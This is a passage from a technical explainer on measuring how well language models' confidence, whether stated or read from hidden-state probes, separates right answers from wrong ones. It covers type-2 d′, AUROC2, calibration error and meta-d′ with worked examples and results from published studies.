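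In human data, the objection matters less than the theory suggests. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including phi, gamma and AUROC2, on six large datasets from two-choice tasks. All 17 fell, as they should, when he corrupted a few percent of the confidence ratings. Overall confidence affected the measures only weakly, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task.

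### Type-2 d′ and its assumption

Type-2 d′ is another attempt to remove the effect of overall confidence, this time from a single threshold:

type-2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.841) is 1. For Probe B, type-2 d′ is 0.74 + 0.84, or about 1.59. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same variance, type-2 d′ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations and doesn't depend on the threshold.

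Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that this assumption fails in the setting that psychologists study most. Suppose an ideal observer must say which of two stimuli appeared. The evidence follows a normal curve centered on 0.5 for one stimulus and on −0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ for the task itself is 1. The observer answers according to the sign of the evidence, is right 69% of the time, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from zero. Errors occur only when the evidence falls in the tail of the curve on the wrong side of zero. Wrong answers are therefore most common at confidence near zero and become steadily rarer as confidence rises, so confidence in them does not follow a normal curve.

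For this observer, type-2 d′ depends heavily on the confidence threshold. With the same evidence, it is 0.40 if the observer rates 93% of its answers as confident and 0.71 if it rates only 18% as confident.

Researchers can check the assumption by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for every point on the ROC curve. This plot, the z-ROC, is a straight line if both sets of scores are normal. Its slope is the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores divided by that of the right answers' scores. The slope is 1 if the variances are equal and below 1 if the right answers' scores are more spread out, in which case type-2 d′ is higher at strict thresholds than at lenient ones.

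Slopes below 1 may be common in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using token log-probability as the confidence signal. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 for the two models trained to follow instructions, and was 0.78 and 0.84 on the two question sets for the model without that training. Cacioli suggests that confidence is high for right answers a model has learned well and low for those it has barely learned, while wrong answers cluster in between.

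The exact slopes deserve little weight. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of standard deviations by fitting the two curves directly, which should give the same number as the slope. For the model without instruction training, this gave 1.17 and 1.38, whereas the slopes were below 1. The scores evidently don't follow normal curves closely, which is a reason to avoid type-2 d′. Log-probabilities also may not behave like a probe's scores, so a probe's slope has to be measured separately.

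### Does the objection apply to a current study?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses type-2 d′ as its main measure. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. For type-2 d′, a "yes" counts as a hit if the model answered the question correctly and as a false alarm if it didn't. They then trained models by making many copies with small random changes to the weights, scoring each copy on both its answers and its yes-or-no judgments, and moving the model towards the changes that scored best. Training raised type-2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

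Raw agreement between a model's judgments and its results can be high even when the judgments discriminate poorly, which is a strong reason to use a type-2 measure. Of three commercial models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement, at 90.7%, but the lowest type-2 d′, at 0.68. It answered 93% of questions correctly and judged that it knew 96% of the answers, so its judgments would often have matched its results even if they were unrelated to correctness. The published rates imply that it judged that it knew the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong.

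Galvin's proof doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns two-choice tasks and these questions were open-ended. The paper lists as an advantage of type-2 d′ that it doesn't require a forced choice. But type-2 d′ is independent of the threshold only if equal-variance normal curves describe the model's confidence, and being able to calculate it doesn't show that they do.

The assumption can be checked for the Qwen models because the paper also gives their AUROC2, calculated from the probability that each model put on "yes" rather than "no". If the assumption holds, AUROC2 should equal Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

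| Qwen2.5 model | Type-2 d′ | AUROC2 if the assumption holds | AUROC2 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B, after | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3B, before | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3B, after | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7B, before | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 7B, after | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In five of the six rows, the two values agree to within about 0.02, so the objection makes little difference for most of these models. The exception is the smallest model before training, whose confidence discriminated much better than its yes-or-no answers suggested. Training raised its AUROC2 by 0.08, whereas type-2 d′ implies a rise of 0.19. The training still worked on all three models, but the increase in type-2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 exaggerates how much the smallest one improved.

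The commercial models gave only yes-or-no answers, so this check isn't possible for them. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same type-2 d′, 0.94 and 0.95, but they could still differ in discrimination because they used very different thresholds. The published rates imply that GPT 5.2 said "yes" to 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with 84% and 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a z-ROC slope of 1, both would have an AUROC2 of about 0.75. With a slope of 0.6, like those Cacioli found for instruction-trained models, GPT 5.2 would have about 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.80.

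The study also tested an existing calibration training method. On the three Qwen models, it lowered ECE to between 0.02 and 0.08 but raised AUROC2 by only 0.03 to 0.04. The ECEs reported before training are less reliable. The smallest model's ECE of 0.80 and AUROC2 of 0.67 can't both come from the same confidence scores, because when 43% of the answers are right, scores that rank answers that well can't have an ECE that high.

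### What probes achieve

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues published an early result on reasoning models. They fitted probes to the hidden states of six open models on grade-school maths, two levels of competition maths, and logic puzzles. They report an AUROC2 above 0.7 and an ECE below 0.1 when a probe was tested on the kind of problem it was trained on, but their tables include an AUROC2 of 0.67 for one model on logic puzzles and an ECE of 0.10 or more in 6 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type. The best AUROC2 was just over 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on the hardest maths problems.

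The two properties came apart when they moved probes to other problems. These results are for one model with 8 billion parameters:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC2 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Grade-school maths | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Grade-school maths | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Logic puzzles | Hardest maths | 0.81 | 0.31 |

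Although its ECE is far better than that of the probe in the fourth row, the probe in the second row barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and no recalibration could fix that. The probe in the fourth row mainly needs recalibrating, since it ranks answers about as well as a probe that was trained on the hardest maths problems and had an AUROC2 of 0.80.

Calibration also peaked earlier than discrimination as a model worked towards an answer. On competition maths, ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way to a candidate answer. The share of answers that the probe classified correctly kept rising, from 69% at the halfway mark to 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at the end.

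Kale compared probes with stated confidence in July 2026, on five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Probes did better on both measures in all three subjects. These figures are averages for confidence measured after the model had answered:

| Subject | Probe's AUROC2 | Gain in AUROC2 over stated confidence | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.756 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.722 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
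| Maths | 0.668 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The gains in AUROC2 are better evidence than the difference in ECE that hidden states hold information missing from the model's stated confidence. As with the forecasting model, recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed much of the difference in ECE, but not the difference in ranking. Still, an AUROC2 of 0.668 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranks the wrong one higher about a third of the time.

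Kale also chose each probe's layer by its ECE on validation data, which favors calibration and may understate how well probes can discriminate. For one 14-billion-parameter model on logic questions, the last layer had the best AUROC2 of the four tested, 0.80, but the worst ECE, 0.24. Probes with nearly equal ECEs can also differ widely in how well they rank answers. Two probes fitted to the eighth layer before the model answered factual questions had ECEs of 0.24 and 0.25 but AUROC2 values of 0.33 and 0.67. Unless the 0.33 is a misprint, the first probe usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

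Kale improved predictions made before the model answers by training a second predictor to reproduce a probe's scores instead of right-or-wrong grades. The probe computed these scores from the hidden states after the answer. AUROC2 rose from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual recall, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on maths. A probability carries more information about an answer than a single grade does, which may explain why it makes a better training target.

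Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report much higher figures, but for an easier task. They gave questions, each with a ready-made answer, to 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and trained probes to classify the answers as right or wrong. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. This isn't strictly AUROC2, because the models didn't produce the answers themselves.

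They also measured signals taken from the model's output. P(True) is the probability a model gives, when asked, that an answer is true, and semantic entropy is based on agreement among sampled answers. On four of the models, these output signals scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. They attribute this gap to models being confident in their misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, the probes' advantage nearly vanished. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple probe that measures how close a hidden state is to the averages for right and wrong answers.

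These results show that hidden states can reveal a false statement that the output signals miss, but they don't show that a probe would catch the model's own mistakes equally well. In Cacioli's data, log-probability separated correct answers very well from randomly chosen wrong ones but hardly at all from wrong answers the model had produced itself, which suggests that the difference might be large. A model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates most plausible. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are more plausible than random errors, so the difference may be smaller on that benchmark. Cho and colleagues don't report calibration error in their main results, so those results bear only on discrimination.

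### Easier questions raise AUROC2

AUROC2's main weakness is that it rises when the underlying task gets easier, even if the judge of the answers is no better. The ideal observer described above, with a d′ of 1, is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.66. Moving the two stimuli further apart, to a d′ of 2, makes it right 84% of the time and raises its AUROC2 to 0.80. The observer uses all the available evidence in both cases, but on the easier task its errors lie further from most of its right answers.

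*The future of metacognition research* warns that AUROC2 is free of confidence bias but still changes with task performance. Fleming and Lau cite a mathematical proof by Galvin and colleagues and experimental evidence for this dependence, which complicates comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues found that probes generally worked better on larger models, but this could be because larger models also tend to answer better. Psychologists designed meta-d′ to correct for task performance. Comparing two signals on the same answers, as Kale did, avoids this problem because performance is identical.

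The mix of questions also affects AUROC2, since a probe can score high by separating easy questions from hard ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates AUROC2 within a single type of item because pooling types with different accuracy and confidence would distort it.

But AUROC2 doesn't always rise and fall with accuracy. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, the model without instruction training became less accurate on trivia questions, falling from 59.2% to 33.6%, but its AUROC2 rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Higher temperatures make a model choose unlikely words more often. The resulting mistakes probably have low log-probabilities, which makes them easier to detect than mistakes the model makes when it picks its most likely answer.

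## Meta-d′ and the correction for task performance

AUROC2 rises when questions get easier, so it isn't a fair way to compare models that differ in accuracy. To correct for this, the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed meta-d′ in 2012, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in the same units as task performance. Dividing it by task performance gives the M-ratio, which Rahnev describes as the dominant measure of metacognition in the last decade. Maniscalco and Lau designed meta-d′ for people who rate their own answers to two-choice questions. A probe can have an M-ratio that would be impossible even for a person with perfect insight into their own evidence, so a probe's M-ratio must be interpreted differently from a person's.

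### Sensitivity and bias in a two-choice task

Suppose a language model reads statements, half of them true, and calls each one "true" or "false". Signal detection theory represents the model's evidence that a statement is true as a single number, x. As in the earlier example with two stimuli, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean here is d′/2 for true statements and −d′/2 for false ones. The model answers "true" whenever x is above a cut-off called the criterion, c.

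Nobody can observe x directly, but two rates are enough to work out both d′ and c. At this level, the hit rate is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. (The type-2 rates in the previous section concern right and wrong answers instead.)

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

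A model that correctly classifies 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Its d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and its criterion is 0. If the criterion moved to −0.5, the model would answer "true" for 85% of the true statements and 49% of the false ones. Its accuracy would fall to 68%, but its d′ would still be 1.05, because only its bias towards "true" would have changed, not its evidence.

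Real models have such leanings. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B simple visual tasks, including one in which it compared the sizes of an upper and a lower circle. According to the curve they fitted to its answers, it would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were the same size.

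### The ideal observer

The ideal observer from the previous section is more confident the further x lies from the criterion. If it has no bias, its chance of being right is

P(right) = σ(d′ · |x|)

where σ is the function that logistic regression also uses. This chance is 0.5 when x is 0 and approaches 1 as x moves away from 0 in either direction. It never falls below 0.5, because an observer whose evidence favored the other answer would have given that answer.

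Confidence and answers both come from x, so d′ and c fix the whole type-2 ROC curve. If an unbiased ideal observer counts an answer as high-confidence when |x| exceeds a threshold τ, then

type-2 hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − τ) / Φ(d′/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − τ) / Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ is again the inverse of z. Moving τ from 0 upwards traces the curve. With a d′ of 1.05, the area under it is about 0.67, which is the highest AUROC2 that anyone could reach on this task by using only the evidence behind the answers.

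Kumaran and colleagues tested whether language models work like this. A model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and it is more likely to give the answer with the higher logit. They asked whether the difference between the two answers' logits behaves like x. A language model computes the same logits every time it sees the same image, so they introduced randomness by varying irrelevant details, such as the position of shapes, while keeping the difficulty constant.

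Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen was more likely to be right when the logit difference was larger. As the images got easier, the difference grew on right answers and shrank on wrong ones. The ideal observer shows the same pattern, because an error on an easy image can happen only when the evidence falls just on the wrong side of the criterion. The paper reports this pattern for the other models tested on the simple tasks. On complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. The size of the logit difference is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the ideal observer's confidence in simple two-choice tasks, and a baseline for judging probes.

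### Fitting meta-d′

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings in the data. Researchers usually estimate it by maximum likelihood. They sort the answers by statement type s (true or false), answer r and confidence level k, count the answers n(s, r, k) in each cell, and find the values that maximize

log L = Σ n(s, r, k) · ln P(k | s, r)

Here P(k | s, r) is the ideal observer's chance of reporting confidence level k, given that it has answered r to a statement of type s. It equals the area under the normal curve between the two thresholds that mark off level k, divided by the whole area on that side of the criterion. The fit adjusts meta-d′ and the thresholds, and keeps the criterion in the same proportion to meta-d′ as c is to d′.

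Because each probability already takes the answer as given, the number of right answers doesn't help to determine meta-d′ in the way it determines d′. The two can therefore differ, and

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

compares them. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the ideal observer's would be. Fleming and Lau interpret 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. Some researchers subtract d′ instead of dividing by it, which avoids extreme values when d′ is close to zero.

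### Probe B against the ideal observer

Suppose the 1,000 answers from earlier sections were responses to 500 true and 500 false statements of equal difficulty. Suppose also that the model is right on 70% of each kind and that Probe B's scores have the same distribution for both. The model's d′ is then 1.05.

Probe B's AUROC2 of 0.786 is well above the ideal observer's 0.67. If the ideal observer had only two confidence levels, as Probe B does, its AUROC2 would be at most 0.63. At Probe B's type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.20, the ideal observer would have a hit rate of 0.44, compared with 0.77 for Probe B.

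With two scores, the fit comes down to two equations, where m stands for meta-d′:

Φ(m/2 − τ) / Φ(m/2) = 0.771

Φ(−m/2 − τ) / Φ(−m/2) = 0.200

The solution is m = 2.56 and τ = 0.77, so the M-ratio is 2.56 / 1.05, or about 2.4. A single point on the type-2 ROC curve determines this solution because, as Fleming and Lau explain, the ideal curves for different values of d′ don't overlap. The model answers 70% of the statements correctly, but Probe B's scores are as informative about its answers as an ideal observer's confidence would be if that observer answered 90% correctly.

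Probe A's score never varies, so it has no such point and its data can't determine meta-d′. Splitting its answers into "high" and "low" at random would give a meta-d′ of about 0.

### Information that the answer did not use

An observer that answers and rates its confidence from the same evidence could not have an M-ratio of 2.4 on statements of equal difficulty. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* distinguishes first-order accounts of confidence, in which the signals behind the answer also produce the confidence, from second-order accounts, in which confidence also uses other signals. A first-order observer can't detect its own errors, because it would have answered differently if its evidence had pointed the other way.

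Probe B can detect errors. Only 40% of the answers it scores 0.60 are right, which is worse than guessing in a two-choice task. Someone who had graded a sample of these answers could switch all 400 to the other choice, making 240 right instead of 160. This would raise the model's accuracy from 70% to 78% and its d′ from 1.05 to 1.54. Judged against the improved answers, Probe B's M-ratio would be about 1.2. Most of the excess over 1 therefore comes from information that the model didn't use when it answered. The rest occurs because the two groups, now 90% and 60% right, differ more in difficulty than the normal curves allow for.

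Probes usually have more opportunity to find such information than people in experiments do, because researchers fit a probe to hundreds or thousands of grades, while people often rate their confidence without being told which answers were right. A probe can therefore learn to give low scores to misconceptions that the model's own evidence strongly favors.

A probe can also use more of the hidden state. At a model's last layer, the choice between "true" and "false" depends essentially on the hidden state's position along one direction, but the probe can use any other direction that predicts the grades.

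### Questions of mixed difficulty

A probe can also have an M-ratio above 1 by separating easy questions from hard ones, without any information about individual answers. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, describe an extreme case. On half of the trials there is nothing to see, so people guess and are right 50% of the time. On the other half, the stimulus is obvious and everyone is right, which makes overall accuracy 75%. People would report low confidence whenever there is nothing to see and high confidence whenever the stimulus is obvious, which gives an AUROC2 of 0.83. An ideal observer with 75% accuracy on trials of equal difficulty would have an AUROC2 of only 0.71.

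Much milder mixtures also have a large effect. Suppose the model in the running example is right on 90% of 500 easy statements and 50% of 500 hard ones, again 70% overall, and a probe scores every easy statement 0.90 and every hard one 0.50. Within each half, all the scores are the same, so the probe does no better than Probe A. But over all 1,000 answers it has an AUROC2 of 0.74, a meta-d′ of 2.08, an M-ratio of about 2 and an ECE of zero.

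Rahnev and Fleming measured the effect in data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. The original experiment had adjusted the contrast continually to keep accuracy near 71%. Analyzing all the contrasts together, instead of only each person's most common one, raised AUROC2 by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178 but did not significantly change d′. The increase was larger for people who had seen a wider range of contrasts. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one difficulty level or, if that isn't possible, analyzing each level separately and averaging the results.

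That advice is hard to follow with language models. An experimenter can set the contrast of an image but has no comparable way to set the difficulty of a statement about history. An ordinary question set mixes difficulties, so an M-ratio calculated from it is probably too high. Dividing by d′ corrects for the average difficulty but not for the spread. Judging whether a probe tracks single answers requires separate controls for difficulty.

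### What "efficiency" means for a probe

Psychologists call the M-ratio a measure of metacognitive efficiency because, for one person, it can indicate how much of the evidence behind a decision also informs the confidence rating. With a probe, d′ describes the language model and meta-d′ describes a separately trained classifier, so the ratio is not a proportion and can exceed 1.

The M-ratio can still serve as a benchmark. An ideal readout of the model's own evidence would have an M-ratio of 1 on questions of equal difficulty. A probe with a ratio well below 1 may therefore be less useful than the logit difference, which takes no extra work to obtain. A probe with a ratio above 1 must be picking up information the model didn't use in its answer, differences in difficulty between questions, or both, and the M-ratio alone can't show which.

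If researchers compare several signals on the same answers, d′ is the same for all of them, so M-ratio and meta-d′ give the same ranking. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ matters only when the answers come from different models or tasks. Even then, a higher M-ratio doesn't make a probe more useful for deciding which answers to check, because that depends on uncorrected discrimination.

A different ratio, the meta-d′ of a model's stated confidence divided by the meta-d′ of a probe on the same answers, is closer to the ordinary meaning of efficiency. It would estimate how much of the recoverable information the model's stated confidence conveys. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) makes a similar comparison, though not about correctness. Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their yes-or-no reports were no better than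 chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.5007. In the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the alterations, linear probes on the same activations detected the changes with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### How well the correction works in people

Rahnev's test of 17 measures is the best evidence on whether the M-ratio does what Maniscalco and Lau intended. He tested how each measure depends on task performance by comparing easy and hard conditions in three datasets with 970 people in all. He tested how it depends on overall confidence by recoding the ratings in three datasets so that they leaned low or high. The table gives the average change as Cohen's d, a difference in standard deviations. An ideal measure would have zeros in both columns.

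| Measure | Easier task | Higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| AUROC2 divided by its ideal value | −0.39 | 0.09 |

Meta-d′ by itself depends on task performance as much as AUROC2 does. Dividing it by d′, which gives the M-ratio, removes most of the dependence but slightly overcorrects, so people appear a little less efficient on easier tasks. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrects much more. None of the 17 measures was clearly better than the M-ratio overall, and Rahnev still recommends it as the default.

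A similar correction divides AUROC2 by the value for an ideal observer with the same d′ and criterion. For Probe B, this gives 0.786 / 0.67, or about 1.2. The corrected AUROC2 depends less on overall confidence than the M-ratio does, but more on task performance. It has a practical advantage for probes because AUROC2 accepts continuous scores, whereas fitting meta-d′ requires grouping the scores into levels first. Rahnev notes that nobody knows how much information this grouping loses.

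Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found the same slight overcorrection in a public collection of confidence experiments, among people with a d′ above 0.5 and at least 400 trials each. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each one-unit increase in d′. Some individual values were also implausible. The median M-ratio was 0.8, but about 2.4% of people had a negative value and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, those shares were 4% and 10%. Many of these extreme values result from dividing by a small and noisy d′, so Rahnev advises using tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy.

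He also examined how many trials each measure needs. When he calculated the measures separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of results had an average correlation of only 0.42 with 50 trials, but 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Results from different days agreed much less. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio had a test–retest reliability of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for d′. That finding rests on one dataset of 70 people, and some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the people between days. A probe with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, but its M-ratio will still vary between samples of questions.

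### Three language models rating their own answers

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They measured stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, in three tasks with exactly two choices. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

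| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

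All nine M-ratios are below 1, ranging from 0.65 to 0.90, so stated confidence was always less informative than the ideal observer's would have been. AUROC2 and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5 had almost the same M-ratio on the first two tasks, but its AUROC2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73. This was mostly because GPT-5 had less evidence for judging its answers about speech and writing, which AUROC2 alone does not distinguish from being much worse at judging them.

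When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, AUROC2 and the M-ratio generally agreed. To show that the two measures can conflict, they compared DeepSeek on the first task with Mistral on the second. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC2 (0.80 against 0.67), but Mistral has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69). Both differences are statistically significant. Few people would need to compare different models on different tasks, but comparing one model across tasks is more realistic.

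Differences in d′ don't explain all of the variation in AUROC2, which is also lower when a model uses few points on the rating scale. The models used the full five-point scale only on the first task, and Mistral used essentially two points on the missing "the" task. Its meta-d′ on that task was 0.86, which corresponds to an AUROC2 of about 0.64 for an unbiased ideal observer with a fine scale, but its measured AUROC2 was only 0.55. The first task had both the highest d′ and the fullest use of the scale, so the correlation of 0.9 probably overstates the effect of d′. Coarse ratings affect meta-d′ less because the fit also estimates the thresholds.

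The M-ratios are also likely to be too high because Servajean and Servajean did not separate the texts by difficulty. Some reviews are plainly positive and others ambiguous, and a model's M-ratio could rise because its confidence tracks that difference. In Rahnev and Fleming's data, a fairly narrow range of contrasts added 0.178 to the M-ratio, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models on the first task.

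Other published M-ratios don't always measure the same thing. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, report values from 0.62 to 0.92 for the stated confidence of six models, but their questions included four-option items and maths problems with free answers. They also calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence of right and wrong answers. Their d′ therefore doesn't measure how well a model did the task, and dividing by it can't correct for task performance. Cacioli abandoned the M-ratio for open-ended questions because they involve no two-choice decision from which to calculate d′.

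### Running the analysis on a probe

No published study appears to calculate meta-d′ for a confidence probe. Liu and colleagues list studies that apply meta-d′ or a similar measure to a model's highest output probability, its judgments about its own knowledge, and its confidence in two-choice answers, but none that use a probe on hidden states. The analysis would not be difficult, since a true/false task provides everything it needs.

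The researcher would collect equal numbers of true and false statements, ask a model to label each one, and save the label, the logits of "true" and "false", and a hidden state. The statements should be neither too hard nor too easy. Rahnev excluded people with accuracy below 60% or above 95% because their scores can be unstable. After tests with simulated data, Servajean and Servajean doubled their sample for the task on which d′ exceeded 3. The researcher could instead show the model a true and a false statement together and ask it to pick the true one. This format makes the assumption of equal variances more plausible.

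A single linear probe is a poor choice for predicting correctness on this task. If the hidden state encodes the evidence x along some direction, a "true" answer is more likely to be right when x is high, but a "false" answer is more likely to be right when x is low. Correctness therefore depends on the distance of x from the criterion, and a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries cannot increase on both sides of the criterion. One solution is to fit separate probes to the "true" and "false" answers. Another is to train a probe to estimate the probability that the statement is true, and use one minus that estimate when the model answers "false". Otherwise, a low meta-d′ might reflect the probe's linearity instead of a lack of information in the hidden state.

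The researcher would calculate d′ and c from the model's labels on held-out statements and divide the probe's scores into perhaps four to six levels, using cut-offs chosen on the training data. The input for the fit is the number of answers for each combination of statement type, label and level. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) is free software that calculates all 17 of Rahnev's measures from the statement types, labels and confidence levels. It can also estimate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data.

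The same calculation should be run on the size of the logit difference and on the model's stated confidence. All three signals share one d′, so any difference between their M-ratios comes from the signals. If the probe has an M-ratio of 1.3 and the logit difference has one of 1.2, most of the excess over 1 is probably due to mixed difficulty or a poor fit of the normal curves, and the probe adds little. If the logit difference has an M-ratio of 0.8, the probe contains a good deal of information that the logit difference doesn't. Repeating the analysis within groups of similar difficulty would help show whether that information is about individual answers.

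Such a study would need far more than Rahnev's minimum of 100 trials per person. Psychologists average over many people, which cancels much of the noise, but a study of one probe on one model has only one M-ratio. GPT-5's M-ratio on speech and writing had a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.92 with 10,000 sentences. Since such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, 400 sentences would have given an interval from about 0.6 to 1.15, too wide to tell whether GPT-5 fell short of the ideal observer.

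## Measures for open-ended answers

People mostly ask language models for a name, a number or an explanation. A model does not choose between two options when it answers such questions, so there is no d′ to compare its confidence with.

### Correctness in place of the stimulus

The model can answer the question about Hungerford, for example, by naming any country. The question does not have two kinds of stimulus or two possible responses, and no answer would count as a false alarm.

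Converting accuracy into d′ doesn't work either. The formula d′ = 2z(accuracy), which gives the 1.05 of the running example, is for an unbiased observer choosing between two equally common options. It assumes that guessing would be right half the time, but guesses at trivia are almost always wrong. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli recorded an accuracy of 42.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions. The formula gives this model a d′ of −0.37, which would wrongly imply that it did worse than guessing.

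Some researchers therefore relabel the answers, treating right ones as true statements and wrong ones as false statements. They count confidence above a middle cut-off as one response and confidence below it as the other, and use finer levels on each side as the ratings. Dai and Wang's calculation, described in the previous section, works this way. Servajean and Servajean mention relabelling as a way to use meta-d′ on open-ended questions but warn that it may break the method's assumptions, so some researchers avoid it.

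Relabeling requires assuming that confidence is normally distributed for both right answers and wrong answers, with the same variance, and that the "response" is a decision separate from the confidence rating. The second assumption is false by definition, because a cut-off on the confidence scale determines the response.

This fixes the M-ratio at 1 unless the two normal curves have different variances. Suppose the variances are equal and the curves lie D standard deviations apart. The shares of right and wrong answers above the middle cut-off then give a d′ of D. Meta-d′ is fitted to how confidence varies among the answers on each side of the cut-off. Those answers come from the same two curves, so meta-d′ is also D and the M-ratio is 1. AUROC2 rises from 0.64 for a poor signal with a D of 0.5 to 0.92 for a good one with a D of 2, but the M-ratio is 1 for both.

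Cacioli's data show this in practice. The first version of the study relabelled answers in this way, and the second withdrew the results. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. These are the figures for 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1, with d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio from the first version and the other columns from the second:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ after relabelling | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
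|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.427 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.428 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.543 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 0.600 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.747 |

In a two-choice task, d′ measures how well the model answers. The d′ used here is the type-2 d′ from an earlier section, which measures discrimination. It is highest for the least accurate model and lowest for the most accurate one. Under the equal-variance assumption, the four values of d′ imply AUROC2 values of 0.87, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.75, all within 0.02 of the measured ones. Dividing meta-d′ by this d′ therefore divides one estimate of discrimination by another estimate of the same quantity.

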